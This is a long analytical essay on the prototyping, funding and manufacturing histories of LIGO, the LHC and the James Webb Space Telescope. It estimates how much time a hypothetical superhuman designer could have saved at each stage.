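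The first 10 m dipole arrived in December 1993, more than four years after the order. Engineers found a short circuit in the heavy conductors that feed the coils and hurried to fix it for a special Council session in April 1994. The magnet passed the operating field of 8.4 T before its first quench and passed 9 T within two quenches. After it was warmed up and cooled again, it went above 9 T before quenching.

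CERN Courier calls this performance misleading because it made the LHC look easy to build. CERN did not test another magnet as good for six years. The next generation of prototypes quenched at varying field strengths and often needed retraining, so engineers changed the collars and the coil layout.

The long magnets also made an old problem urgent. When the field rises, stray currents flow between touching strands of the cable and distort the field. Some of these effects grow with the cube of the cable's width, and the LHC's cable was wide. The SSC's engineers had not solved this problem when Congress cancelled their project in 1993. CERN solved it at the end of the 1990s by oxidising the strands' thin tin-silver coating in a controlled way, which set the resistance between strands.

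A magnet that works alone may not work in a row, where magnets share current and helium. CERN therefore joined 10 m dipoles and quadrupoles (focusing magnets) into String 1, a 53 m section that reproduced half of the LHC's repeating pattern of magnets. String 1 ran from 1994 to 1997, according to Parma's *Construction Experience of the LHC Cryostats*, and the CERN Council approved the LHC during the test's first year. The first 15 m prototype magnet reached the operating field in 1998. Parma dates String 2, a 106 m section with nearly final cryostats (the vacuum-insulated vessels around the magnets), to between 1998 and 2000.

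The strings were too short to reveal rare defects. CERN eventually made about 65,000 electrical joints between magnets, and before the 2008 accident the team had estimated that one joint in 10,000 would be defective. A string of a few magnets would almost certainly not include a defective joint.

### A mirror for JWST

NASA rates how well proven a technology is on a scale from 1 to 9, the technology readiness level (TRL). At level 3 someone has shown that the critical part of an idea works, and at level 6 a model or prototype has worked in a relevant environment, which for JWST's mirror meant extreme cold and the shaking of a launch. In 1996 the mirror was at level 3. The design then called for 50 m² of mirror weighing 1,000 kg, or 20 kg/m². According to Stahl's *JWST Mirror Technology Development Results*, Hubble's mirror weighed 180 kg/m² and the Keck telescope's 2,000 kg/m². The Spitzer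 space telescope's mirror weighed 28 kg/m² but was only 0.85 m across. Between 1998 and 2004 NASA and its partners spent over $40 million developing the mirror technology JWST needed.

The work began with a beryllium mirror 0.53 m across. When engineers cooled it, its surface bent by about 90 nm, partly in a quilted pattern that followed the ribs on its back. The mechanical model hadn't predicted the quilting. After several design iterations, the engineers could model it and wrote design rules that prevented it in the next beryllium mirror. They also tested correcting any remaining bending by measuring the mirror's errors when it was cold and polishing the opposite errors into it when it was warm. They predicted a final cold error of 14.4 nm and measured 18.8 nm, within the 23.7 nm allowed for each flight segment.

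Two 1.6 m mirrors of thin glass on graphite composite took much longer to make than expected. They also performed much worse when cold, because the glass and the composite shrank by different amounts and the structure was too flexible.

NASA and the Department of Defense then ran a competition. Five firms drew up eight designs in 1999, and three went on to build mirrors 1.3 to 1.4 m across. One of the three designs didn't fit the telescope of the main contractor NASA had chosen, so NASA used cold tests to choose between the other two, Ball Aerospace's beryllium mirror and Kodak's glass one. Between 30 and 55 K, the glass mirror changed shape by 40 nm and the beryllium mirror by 7 nm. The glass had also deformed on cooling in ways its makers had not expected and could not fully explain. NASA chose beryllium in September 2003.

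Some of the most useful tests did not require a mirror. Beryllium creeps, meaning it slowly changes shape under stress, and each mirror segment was allowed to change by only 1.8 nm between delivery and the end of the mission. Draper Laboratory stressed samples to 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 pounds per square inch and found significant creep at the two higher stresses but almost none at 2,000. The engineers therefore set 2,000 pounds per square inch as the limit for stress left in any part of the mirror.

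The competition mirrors had also been too light. Ball's weighed 15.6 kg/m², but a mirror that light was too flexible and could not survive launch, so NASA raised the limit to 26.5 kg/m². Engineers shook an unpolished flight segment and blasted it with sound. They measured a surface change of 10.6 nm, but the measurement's uncertainty was 14 nm, too large to show whether the segment met the 2.9 nm requirement. NASA relied on a computer model to judge that, and the model predicted a change of 1.6 nm.

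### Nine other new technologies

A review in January 2007 assessed the mirror and nine other technologies, and in April the reviewers confirmed that all ten had reached TRL 6. *James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) Technology Discussion For APPEL Forum*, a 2008 presentation by John Decker, the programme's deputy manager, describes what each technology had to do and is the source of the entries below.

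| Technology | What JWST needed beyond existing hardware |
|---|---|
| Near-infrared detectors | 2,048 × 2,048 pixels with very low noise at 37 K |
| Detector electronics | A chip that digitises signals beside the cold detectors, so that faint signals need not travel down 4 m of cable |
| Mid-infrared detectors | 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, against Spitzer's 256 × 256, and far fewer stray electrons |
| Refrigerator | Cooling to 6 K at least 10 m from the compressors; the best earlier 6 K coolers needed about 100 times more power per watt of cooling |
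| Microshutters | Tiny shutters that let an instrument split the light of up to 100 objects at once, instead of one |
| Heat switch | Good conduction without power when closed, and the ability to open at any temperature from 22 to 306 K |
| Sunshield coating | A thin coating that reflects sunlight, conducts static charge away and does not crack or corrode |
| Mirror alignment | Software that aligns 18 segments using images from a science camera |
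| Backplane | A large composite frame that keeps its shape in extreme cold |

Engineers built a working one-sixth-scale model of the telescope to develop the alignment software. They also built a section of the backplane and measured how it moved as the temperature changed, to test their predictions. After the 2007 review, NASA continued testing the design by cooling a one-third-scale sunshield and a full-size copy of the observatory's core, according to the agency.

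JWST's mirrors and detectors took a long time to develop, and nobody forecast their progress well. NASA's *James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) Independent Comprehensive Review Panel (ICRP) Final Report* (2010) notes that it is difficult to predict how long a new technology will take, and that JWST's developments between 2002 and 2008 took longer than forecast, in years when the project was short of money. The competition mirrors took 60% longer to make than their builders had predicted. For the first full segment, the contractors corrected their schedule for everything that had gone wrong in the competition. Government reviewers still expected the segment to take 75% longer than the corrected schedule, and it took about 150% longer.

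By the end, though, technology wasn't holding up the project. In 2006 NASA moved the start of JWST's final design phase from January 2007 to July 2008 but kept the original date for proving the technologies, so they were ready 18 months before the new start date.

### What a perfect simulation could have replaced

Engineers built some prototypes mainly to settle disputes that better calculation could have resolved. The field inside a magnet follows known equations, so a perfect simulation could have ended the dispute over CERN's two-channel dipole and made the long prototype with the older layout unnecessary. NASA could have skipped the glass-and-graphite mirrors and the 15 kg/m² target once the materials' shrinkage and stiffness had been measured. Calculation could also have replaced much of the one-sixth-scale telescope, and probably the 1998 run of Caltech's 40 m interferometer, since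 the behaviour of light between known mirrors is calculable.

The simulation would still need data. Engineers had to measure how much current a cable carries at 1.8 K, the resistance between its strands, how much beryllium creeps and how evenly it shrinks, how well a gold coating sticks at 28 K, and how strong glued joints are after repeated cooling. Most of these tests use a small sample, which is much quicker to make than a 10 m magnet.

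Manufacturing variation is harder to get around. CERN's first 10 m dipole worked, but CERN could not get another as good for six years, which is the best argument for prototypes. If the cause was a design that tolerated too little variation, a superhuman designer could have found one that tolerated more. If the cause was how workers wound and clamped the coils, people would still have had to make more coils. CERN changed both the design and the manufacturing before the results became consistent, so we can't tell from the record which was the cause.

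### Deciding and making

JWST's mirror programme has the clearest breakdown of time. The firms spent about a year on paper designs before building began in 2000, and the board that chose beryllium met three times between spring and September 2003. Together, these stages took about a year and a half of the programme's nine years. Nearly all the rest went on making, cooling and measuring mirrors.

A missing idea did hold up work on the mirrors at one point. In 1999 NASA could not measure a test mirror accurately inside its cold vacuum chamber, because the mirror and the measuring instrument moved too much relative to each other. It then hired an engineer who, on an unrelated visit to a company, had seen a laboratory set-up that could freeze such motion. A new firm built a version for $60,000 in six months. A designer who knew what was in every laboratory would have thought of this solution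 at once, but building it would still have taken six months.

At CERN, up to two years passed between the first model's success and the orders for long magnets, though engineers were building other hardware during that time. Redesign took up some of the four years between the first 10 m and the first 15 m prototypes. Together, these two intervals imply that decisions took four years or less.

Any estimate of how much of LIGO's prototyping time a better designer could have saved is mostly guesswork. To reduce noise, researchers measure it, guess the cause, change the hardware and measure again, and a better designer would make better guesses. But getting the hardware working was also slow. A French group that started in the early 1980s planned on five or six years just to get a 5 to 10 m prototype running.

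| | LIGO | LHC | JWST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype work | 1980 to 1998, 18 years | 1986 to 1998, 12 years | 1998 to January 2007, about 9 years |
| Part before construction began | 14 years | 12 years | About 6 years |
| Time spent deciding what to try next | 3 to 9 years (a guess) | Up to 4 years | 1 to 2 years (mirror only) |

The count of LIGO's prototyping years starts with the NSF's funding of the two American prototypes. Starting from MIT's 1974 proposal would add six years, most of which had very little funding. The LHC's count ends with the 15 m prototype, and including String 2 would add two years that overlapped with construction.

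## Getting approval, money and a site

LIGO's leaders asked for construction money in December 1989, and construction began in July 1994. CERN received its first full-size prototype magnet for the LHC in December 1993 and waited another year for the project's approval. JWST's engineers had proved all their new technologies 18 months before the final design phase began. Technical doubt caused some of the delays, but arguments over money and management caused most of them.

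### LIGO's first money

In 1984 Caltech and MIT agreed to design and build LIGO together, with Weiss, Thorne and Drever sharing the leadership. Two years later an NSF committee spent a week examining the science, the prototypes, the costs and what industry could make. According to Thorne and Weiss, the committee enthusiastically endorsed LIGO's technical feasibility but advised the NSF not to consider a construction proposal until the project had a single director. In 1987 Caltech appointed its former provost, Rochus Vogt, to the post, and he and four colleagues submitted the proposal in December 1989.

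The National Science Board, which oversees the NSF, approved construction five months later, but Congress was harder to convince. According to the American Institute of Physics's *LIGO* (1999), a member of the House subcommittee that handled the NSF's budget asked the agency's director in 1990 what the great loss would be if nobody built LIGO. The subcommittee cut the request to zero, the Senate did the same, and LIGO ended up with $500,000 for research. NSF officials had earlier hoped for about $100 million in the 1990 budget, according to Buderi's *Going After Gravity*.

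In 1991 Tony Tyson, an astrophysicist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, told the House science committee that LIGO would not be sensitive enough to measure gravitational waves and that small projects would make better use of the money. The Scientist reported that the committee's members later voted to remove the construction money. The House again offered $500,000, but this time the Senate provided the full request, and on 27 September negotiators from the two chambers settled on $23.5 million. AIP does not explain why the senators changed their minds.

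Tyson had a point, since LIGO's first detectors never found a gravitational wave. A better calculation in 1991 would not have fully answered him, because a full answer required a proven design for the advanced detectors, including a laser that nobody demonstrated until 2005.

LIGO also needed two sites. Vogt had tried to put one at the radio observatory in Green Bank, West Virginia, according to *Rainer Weiss Oral History Interview* (Cohen, 2000). On 19 February 1992 the NSF's director, Walter Massey, announced that LIGO would go to Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana. Members of Congress from both states attended, and the speakers spent much of the half-hour event on jobs and local benefits. *How To Kill A Gravitational Wave* (2016), an opinion column in Inside Science, attributes LIGO's survival to this kind of political support rather than its scientific merits. But Congress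 had granted the full request five months before the announcement, so the choice of sites can't have been the whole reason, though it probably helped to keep the money coming.

### A new director and a new plan

LIGO had approval to spend $212 million on construction and related research over four years, or $53 million a year. Congress gave it $23.5 million for 1992, and AIP's *NSF FY 1995 Budget Request* (1994) lists $20 million for 1993 and $35 million for 1994. Together, these amounts were about half of what a four-year schedule needed for those three years.

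The project's own troubles made things worse. A conflict between Vogt and Drever ended with Drever's removal from the project. Caltech Archives' *Barry C. Barish Oral History Interview* describes the technical and project reviews of 1992–93 as "disastrous", and the NSF froze LIGO's spending in 1993. According to Caltech Archives' *Thomas A. Tombrello Oral History Interview on LIGO*, Vogt had difficulty leading the growing project. He lost the directorship after a meeting with the NSF in January 1994, and the Caltech physicist Barry Barish took over in February.

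Barish found a design that had hardly changed in the five years since 1989. Cohen's *Interview with Barry C. Barish* gives the example of the argon-gas laser, which the team had kept when it could have moved to a solid-state one. Barish switched to solid-state lasers, which were more powerful, according to the biographies on the Universities Research Association's *Board of Trustees* page. A superhuman designer would have kept the design up to date during those five years at almost no cost.

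By September 1994 LIGO had an approved new cost estimate and schedule. Senators had barred the NSF from committing any 1995 money to LIGO until the National Science Board approved a new management plan. In November the Board agreed to add $84.7 million to the $212 million for construction and research, an increase of 40%. According to AIP, the increase included $36.6 million because construction would take seven years instead of four, or about $12 million for each additional year, as well as $16 million for more staff and $9 million for extra contingency.

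Planning counts as design thinking, so a superhuman designer could have produced Barish's estimate and schedule in days. A convincing plan might also have got LIGO through the reviews of 1992–93. But it would not have reconciled Vogt and Drever or made Vogt better at running a large organisation.

Advanced LIGO also had to wait for money. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration finished its reference design in about 1999, and the NSF funded construction in 2008. Only part of that gap was a wait for money, because the laser power wasn't demonstrated until 2005, about when the initial detectors reached their design sensitivity. The parts were ready in 2010, just as the initial detectors finished observing. If the NSF had paid in 2005, LIGO might have had the parts up to three years sooner, but it would have had to cut short the observations it had built the initial detectors to make. The wait for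 money therefore delayed Advanced LIGO by somewhere between zero and three years.

### The Super Collider loses its approval

In October 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, which the United States was building in Texas. Barish had led a team designing an experiment for it, and the cancellation left him free to take over LIGO. The government had chosen the collider's site in November 1988, and Texas had promised a billion dollars. The design kept changing after that, and by 1990 the engineers had increased the inner diameter of the magnet coils from 40 to 50 mm and doubled the energy at which protons would enter the main ring.

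The same year, the chairman of a House subcommittee asked Massey whether projects like LIGO take on a political life of their own once started, so that nobody can cut them. Massey said yes, and people laughed. But Congress did cancel the Super Collider after construction had begun.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, studied 30 large federal science projects. AIP's *CRS Analyzes Federal Big Science Projects* (1994) reports that the estimated cost of every cancelled project had risen sharply. Inside Science notes that the analysts also traced many of the overruns to Congress, which had given projects less than they needed in earlier years. Underfunding can therefore cause the cost growth that later becomes a reason to cancel a project. Cost growth does not always lead to cancellation, though. The Board approved LIGO's 40% increase only a year after Congress cancelled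 the Super Collider.

Choosing the wider coils at the outset would have removed one cause of the Super Collider's redesign, but it is much less clear that this would have saved the project. Congress was under pressure to cut spending, and the collider had few foreign partners to object to its cancellation. Europeans had discussed joining, but Schopper recalled that the Americans wanted $100–200 million from them and simply expected them to send it.

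### An LHC with a third of its magnets missing

The LHC already had a site, CERN's own tunnel. In December 1993 Christopher Llewellyn Smith, the incoming director-general, proposed to build the machine over ten years by cutting nearly all of the laboratory's other research except LEP. A panel of outside experts endorsed the design.

Germany and the United Kingdom were unwilling to pay for the budget increase. They persuaded the Council to adopt a voting rule that gave more weight to the countries that paid most. In June 1994, according to Evans's slides at CERN, 17 member states voted for the LHC, but Germany and the United Kingdom blocked it. They wanted extra money from France and Switzerland, because CERN lies on the border between those two countries, which gained most from its spending.

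Baroness Blatch, a British education minister, explained the delay to the House of Lords in July. According to Hansard (1994), the official record of Parliament, she complained that four countries paid 70% of CERN's budget, yet ten countries that together paid 8% could vote to increase it. She said the UK remained firmly committed to the project, and none of her objections concerned the physics or the magnets.

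Germany may also have had a technical doubt. Luciano Maiani, who sat on the Council for Italy at the time and later became director-general, guesses in an interview, *The LHC Timeline* (Maiani and Bonolis, 2017), that Björn Wiik, director of the DESY laboratory in Hamburg, did not believe a two-in-one magnet would work. Maiani says a long prototype that reached CERN just before the December 1994 Council meeting settled the matter. The first 10 m dipole had arrived a year earlier, so he may be thinking of the row of such magnets that sustained 8.36 tesla in December 1994, shown in a photograph in Physics Today's *CERN Council Decides to Build LHC Now—and Pay for It Later* (1997). Either way, CERN had working two-in-one magnets before the vote, but the Council still could not agree to pay for all the magnets the machine needed.

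Llewellyn Smith and Evans therefore proposed to install only two-thirds of the magnets. On 16 December the Council approved a machine that would reach 10 TeV in 2004 and 14 TeV by 2008, once the missing magnets were added (CERN 1994). France and Switzerland made voluntary contributions. The other members' payments would not rise with inflation until 1998 and would then rise by 1% a year, with inflation assumed to be 2%. Lorenzo Foà, CERN's research director, expected its staff to shrink from 3,000 to 2,300 within ten years (*Meeting an Unprecedented Challenge*, 1995).

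Evans said in CERN Courier that building the LHC in two stages "would have been a terrible thing to do", and Maiani recalls that many people thought the cooling system made it impossible. But the two-stage plan got the project approved and gave Llewellyn Smith about two years to find money outside the member states. Japan announced a contribution in June 1995, followed by India, Russia and Canada in 1996. The United States tentatively committed $530 million. The cancellation of the Super Collider helped CERN get the American commitment, because it left American physicists without a machine and an American committee recommended spending some of the freed money on the LHC. But the cancellation had also weakened support for CERN, since several European governments asked why they should pay for a collider if the Americans had given up on theirs.

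In the summer of 1996 Germany announced that it wanted to cut its payments to CERN because of the cost of reunification. The UK asked for the same cut, and the two countries together paid more than a third of the budget. At its December meeting the Council cut all members' payments by 7.5% for 1997, 8.5% for the next three years and 9.3% after that, compared with the amounts foreseen in 1994. Maiani puts the total loss over the construction period at 600–700 million Swiss francs. The Council also approved a single-stage machine for 2005, with loans and with payments spread out to 2008. Physics Today quoted the Dutch delegate, Bernard de Wit, as saying that it all worked on paper but there was no contingency.

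The plan was therefore for the LHC to reach full energy three years earlier with less money from its members. Evans thought a financial crisis was inevitable from that point.

### The cost crisis of 2001

In 1999 CERN asked firms to quote for a first batch of magnets, and the prices were about twice what it had planned. Evans thought the firms were charging for risks they didn't yet understand, so he advised CERN to refuse the offers and spend more on prototypes. When CERN asked again in 2001, the prices were about 30% above plan. Better technical evidence probably saved a good deal of money, though Maiani doesn't separate its effect from that of a larger order.

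Maiani, by then director-general, asked every group what it had spent and what it still needed. At the time of approval, he says, managers had practised "planning for success", in which someone who needed 100 had to promise to manage with 80. This time people refused to make such promises. The machine would cost about 480 million francs more than planned, an 18% increase. Computing, detectors and other work brought the total increase to 850 million. He gave the figures to the member states' finance committee on 19 September 2001, and the Dutch delegate asked him to resign at once.

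CERN cut its other research, planned to shut down its existing accelerators for the whole of 2005, and borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank. The Council extended the period of constant budgets by two years, to 2011, and the LHC's start moved from 2005 to mid-2007.

The shortage of money probably did not cause the two-year delay. Managers had learned that factories could not finish the superconducting cable before the end of 2005, so a start that year was impossible. Moving the date also gave CERN two more years of budget to pay its bills. Under the counting rule used here, the delay counts as fabrication time unless the shortage of money slowed cable production, which Maiani does not suggest.

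CERN had avoided another delay a year before. In the summer of 2000, physicists working on LEP found a few events that might have been the Higgs boson, and at the end of the summer they asked to keep the collider running through 2001. LEP was in the tunnel that the LHC needed, and contractors were due to break through into it early in 2001. CERN calculated that stopping them would cost about 120 million francs. Maiani also worked out that the signal was so weak that confirming it would take four or five years of running. The Council backed his decision to close LEP. The analysis saved at least a year by showing that a one-year extension would not settle whether the signal was real.

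### JWST's missing reserves

In June 2010 Senator Barbara Mikulski, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, asked for an independent review of JWST's rising cost and slipping schedule. NASA appointed a panel of seven, chaired by John Casani of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The panel reported in October and blamed the problems on budgeting and programme management, "not technical performance", which it called commendable and often excellent.

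The panel traced the trouble to a July 2008 review at which NASA approved the project's budget. Managers had not added up the expected cost of each piece of work, and they had left out problems they already knew about. Senior officials suspected the estimate was optimistic. They moved the launch from June 2013 to June 2014 and added reserves, but most of the reserves fell in later years. The table gives the amounts in millions of dollars. NASA's financial years start in October, so 2009 began in October 2008.

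| | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved budget | 439 | 429 | 365 | 304 | 260 |
| Project's own estimate | 376 | 313 | 191 | 156 | 135 |
| Reserve | 63 | 116 | 174 | 148 | 125 |
| Reserve as a share of the estimate | 17% | 37% | 91% | 95% | 93% |

Goddard Space Flight Center, which managed JWST, required reserves of at least 25% in every year. The project seems to have had ample reserves from 2010 only because its cost estimate was so low. Managers expected to spend 58% less in 2011 than in 2008, although costs normally keep rising after the preliminary design review, which JWST had just passed. When the panel added the cost of known problems and a 25% reserve to the estimate, it found a shortfall of $123 million in 2008, $57 million in 2009 and $341 million in total.

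The shortage took effect immediately. NASA found nearly $70 million more in 2008, but too late to keep managers from postponing $50–70 million of work until 2009. The panel said that postponed work typically costs two to three times as much, because the tasks that depend on it become less efficient. At that rate, the work would have cost $100–210 million in 2009, when the reserve was only $63 million.

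Before 2008, managers routinely planned work for every available dollar and postponed whatever they could not afford. The panel thought this was tolerable while engineers were still developing new technology, though it made the early phase longer. After the 2008 review, NASA promised Congress a cost and a date, but managers kept planning the same way. The project rated its own cost "red" in seven of the next nine quarterly reports. Senior officials took this to mean that the main contractor, Northrop Grumman, was overspending. They added money a little at a time, and the project spent it on old problems before it could pay for new ones.

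NASA's astrophysics division had reason to keep the reserves small, because JWST already took about 40% of the division's budget and a 25% reserve could reach $100 million in a peak year, enough to pay for a small mission. The panel concluded that the division should either have moved the money or told its superiors that the programme was unaffordable.

By October 2010, the earliest possible launch date for JWST was September 2015, 15 months later than promised, and meeting it required about $250 million extra in each of the next two years. The panel warned that without the money the launch would slip into 2016 or later. JWST launched in December 2021 after further delays, some caused by workmanship errors that a 2018 review examined.

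### How a yearly cap lengthens a project

Suppose a project has four years of work costing $100 million a year, and its spending is capped at that amount each year. In the first year a test fails and repairs cost $20 million. If the managers have a $20 million reserve on top of the cap, they pay for the repairs and finish on time. Otherwise they have to postpone $20 million of planned work.

If postponing work added no cost, the project would finish after 4.2 years, about ten weeks late. The next case assumes that postponed work costs twice as much, the lower end of the panel's range, and that managers do it first. Dollar amounts are in millions.

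| Year | Spent on repairs or postponed work | Spent on that year's planned work | Planned work postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

In the fourth year the managers face $160 million of postponed work and have only $100 million to spend. They end the year with $60 million of that work unfinished, plus the $100 million of work planned for that year, which now costs $200 million. At $100 million a year, the remaining $260 million of work takes 2.6 more years. The $20 million problem has extended a four-year, $400 million project to 6.6 years and raised its cost to $660 million.

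Real managers would postpone the tasks that other tasks depended on least, or get the cap raised, as JWST's managers did. LIGO was a milder case, in which three extra years of construction added $36.6 million, 17% of the original $212 million.

A cap on annual spending also limits how much time a faster designer can save. Even if the designer finished every drawing in the first week, the project could still buy only $100 million of work a year. The designer would shorten the project only by lowering its total cost. If human engineers' design work had made up a quarter of the $400 million and the AI did it for nothing, $300 million of work would remain, and the project would take three years instead of four.

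### Which waits better evidence would have shortened

Better technical evidence would not have helped much with the LHC's approval. By the spring of 1994 CERN had a working magnet and an endorsement from outside experts, and the rest of the year went to arguments over who should pay. The 1986 LIGO committee was already satisfied with the technology and asked for a different kind of leadership.

JWST is a harder case, because a superhuman designer could have produced a better cost estimate than the one NASA used. But NASA already had a better one from its independent estimators, who had put the cost of development through 2015 $643 million above the budget that the agency approved. The chair of the review board could decide alone how much to use their estimate, and he recommended a figure about half a billion dollars lower. Officials could have rejected the designer's estimate too. It might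 have carried more weight if it had come from the project's own managers, since officials would then have had two high estimates and no low one. The panel also believed that JWST had entered the 2008 review with earlier funding problems and poor decisions, which a better estimate in 2008 could not have undone.

Funded development of JWST began in 1997. A convincing design might have shortened the wait before it by up to three years, counting from Hubble's repair. The table includes those three years only in the upper figure for that wait.

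| Project | Wait | Years | What better evidence or planning might have saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIGO | For a single director, 1986–87 | Up to 1 | Nothing |
| LIGO | For approval and first money, December 1989 to September 1991 | 1.8 | Little without new hardware |
| LIGO | For sites, a new director and a new plan, September 1991 to July 1994 | 2.8 | 0.5 to 2 years (a guess) |
| LIGO | For Advanced LIGO's money, 2005–08 | 0 to 3 | Nothing |
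| LHC | For approval, December 1993 to December 1994 | 1 | Nothing |
| LHC | During the cost crisis, 2005 to 2007 | 0 to 2 | Little |
| JWST | For funded development, 1989–97 | 5 to 8 | Up to 3 years |
| JWST | For the final design phase, January 2007 to July 2008 | 1.5 | Nothing |
| JWST | Because of low reserves, June 2014 to September 2015 | 1.3 | Up to 1.3 years, if officials had believed the estimate |

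In total, LIGO waited about 5 to 9 years for decisions and money, the LHC 1 to 3 years, and JWST 8 to 11 years. If we count from the later start dates, December 1989 for LIGO and August 1998 for JWST, LIGO waited 5 to 8 years and JWST about 3.

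## Making the parts

After approval and funding, factories had to make 1,232 dipoles for the LHC, 18 mirror segments for JWST and 16 km of vacuum tube for LIGO. By then engineers had finished most of the design work. A better designer could still have found quicker ways to make some parts, but any design would have faced limits on how fast a cutter can remove metal and how fast water leaves a steel tube.

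### Cable for the dipoles

Workers wound the LHC's dipole coils from flat cable 15 mm wide. Each cable has 28 or 36 strands, and each strand is a copper wire about a millimetre thick that contains thousands of niobium-titanium filaments. Lebrun (2008), in *Collaborating with industry*, puts the total at 7,000 km. According to Rossi's *LHC meets industry*, wire makers turned about 10,000 billets of alloy, each 76 mm across, into filaments more than 10,000 times thinner. They had to keep the filaments evenly arranged inside the copper along 250,000 km of wire. All the production capacity that earlier colliders had created in the United States and Germany would not have been enough for the LHC.

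CERN expected to send manufacturers a specification and receive finished cable, but the firms could not meet the strict requirements alone. Each of the six firms had its own proprietary process, and CERN had to work out with them which steps controlled the quality of the wire. CERN itself developed the strand coating and the heat treatment, then passed both methods to the manufacturers. It rejected or downgraded less than 1% of the cable.

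This slow start delayed the cable so much that the LHC could not start in 2005. CERN brought in a Finnish company, and a new plant opened in Switzerland, but the last cable did not arrive until November 2005, according to Maiani and Bonolis. More factories would have helped, but only after their owners had learned to make the wire. A superhuman designer who knew from the start which steps mattered might have shortened that learning, which is probably where better design could have saved the most time in manufacturing the LHC.

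### From cable to magnet

Three suppliers, in France, Italy and Germany, made the dipoles' cold masses, the parts of the magnets that run at 1.9 K. They insulated the cable, wound it into long, narrow coils, cured the coils with heat so they would hold their shape, and then locked steel collars around them. Each dipole has four poles, two for each beam, and each pole has an inner and an outer layer of coil.

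At this point technicians passed a current of only 8 A through the coils at room temperature and measured the field. A misplaced turn distorts the field in the same proportion at 8 A as at thousands of amperes, so this quick test could reveal a defect hidden inside the collars. CERN usually analysed the measurements within two hours. If they showed a serious fault, workers had to take the magnet apart, interrupting the production line.

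Workers then added the iron yoke and a steel shell, whose two halves they welded together in a large press. They also had to bend the 30-tonne magnet to follow the beam. With the LHC's bending radius of 2,800 m, the beam's path departs from a straight line by about 9 mm over the length of a dipole. The ends had to be in exactly the right place because they carried small correcting magnets. Rossi says this step needed a great deal of supervision because friction and weld shrinkage determined the final shape. Lorries then took each cold mass to CERN, where a contractor fitted it into its cryostat. Lebrun puts the cryostat work at 425 person-years.

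The German supplier, Babcock Noell, studied the sequence with the University of Hanover to find out how many people and assembly lines each step needed. Winding was the bottleneck. The company planned for two shifts, five days a week, and hired 30–40% more people than the other suppliers. It delivered 3.5 to 4 dipoles a week, while its contract required 3 to 3.3, and finished in November 2005, seven months early. The last dipole from the other firms arrived a year later.

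Rossi writes that even if all three firms had hired more people, they could not all have finished in 2005, because CERN would have run short of components. CERN bought the main components itself and delivered them to the factories, which meant moving 120,000 tonnes of material around Europe. Faster winding at all three firms would also have required faster cable production, and the cable firms were already struggling to meet their deadline.

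### Practice and presses

Workers get faster with practice. A common way to describe this is

time for the nth unit = time for the first × n^(log₂ L),

where L is the learning percentage. If L is 85%, every doubling of the number made cuts the time per unit by 15%, and the 400th unit takes about a quarter as long as the first. That figure is only an illustration. CERN fitted curves of this kind to the dipoles and found a learning percentage between those of shipbuilding and aerospace.

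Each of the three firms trained on prototypes and then made an initial 30 dipoles. Together they passed 10 dipoles a month in the summer of 2003. After an early batch of rejects and a period of good production, defects came back. By then the experienced technicians had become supervisors, and newly hired workers had taken over from them. Small details of the procedure had worked when the experienced technicians did them slowly, but left too little margin for mistakes when the new workers did them quickly.

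A superhuman designer could have prevented some of those defects by writing procedures with more margin for error. Preventing all of them would have been harder, because nobody had yet watched several hundred people make these magnets at full speed.

Rossi estimates that CERN had already saved at least two years by ordering tooling from 1998 onward, before the assembly procedure was settled. The big welding presses were the riskiest purchase. A designer who had produced a perfect procedure in 1998 would have removed that risk, but would not have saved the same two years again, because CERN was no longer waiting for the procedure before ordering the presses.

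### The tunnel and the helium line

CERN had planned to close LEP at the end of 1999, but let it run for another year because excavation for the LHC was late. At the site of the CMS detector, for example, an underground river flowed where the shaft had to go. Engineers froze the ground with liquid nitrogen, dug through it and strengthened the walls before the ground thawed.

Workers began dismantling LEP in January 2001. Some physicists still hoped to restart the collider, and Maiani found that nobody had cut its main power line. He had it recorded in the minutes that he would cut the line himself if it was still there in a week. In May, contractors digging from CERN's older accelerator, which would supply the LHC's protons, broke through into the LEP tunnel. Installation of the LHC's equipment began in 2003.

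Reusing the LEP tunnel may not have saved the LHC much time. LEP, including the tunnel, took less than six years to build, from September 1983 to the first collisions in July 1989. If CERN had started a new tunnel in 1998, it could have finished it before the last dipole arrived in November 2006. But the cost of a new tunnel might have delayed or prevented the LHC's approval.

The helium line ran a year late because CERN found on delivery that it did not meet its specification. Magnets could not go into the ring without it. Lebrun blames technical and managerial errors in production and says CERN itself repaired and reinstalled sections of the line.

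The delay to the whole project seems to have been between zero and one year. Magnet installation ran from 2005 to 2007 and could not have ended before the last dipole had arrived and been assembled into its cryostat, even if the line had been ready earlier. But an earlier line would have let engineers finish some parts of the ring sooner and begin cooling and testing them while magnets were still arriving.

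CERN kept its own staff and outside inspectors in the dipole factories, and similar attention would probably have caught the line's faults sooner. Storing the magnets let engineers sort them by their measured fields and choose a good position for each one. The firm assembling cryostats for the focusing magnets also became insolvent, and CERN took over its work and its suppliers. Rossi says the takeover saved CERN from paying substantial penalties for late delivery.

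### One mirror segment

A JWST mirror segment begins as beryllium powder, which the firm Brush Wellman pressed into hexagonal blanks weighing 553 pounds (251 kg) each. Work on the blanks began in September 2003, and the firm had completed all 18 by August 2005, according to Via Satellite (2005). Each segment then travelled between companies for machining, polishing, assembly, cold tests and coating. Feinberg, Clampin and colleagues, in *James Webb Space Telescope Optical Telescope Element Mirror Development History and Results*, give typical durations for the steps:

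| Step | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Make the beryllium blank | 42 |
| Machine it to shape | 55 |
| Grind and polish it to an error of 150 nm | 100 |
| Attach the mounts and motors, then shake the assembly | 7 |
| Measure its shape in the cold | 8 |
| Remove the motors and some of the mounts | 2 |
| Polish it again to an error of 20 nm | 18 |
| Clean it and coat it with gold | 4 |
| Reassemble it and shake it again | 2 |
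| Test it in the cold | 8 |
| Total | 246 |

That is 4.7 years for one segment if it never has to wait. The whole effort, which also included three smaller mirrors, lasted about 8.5 years, mostly because segments had to wait their turn for a limited number of machines and test chambers. Engineers also had to get the process working on a trial segment first, and it did not become fully repeatable until the third flight mirror.

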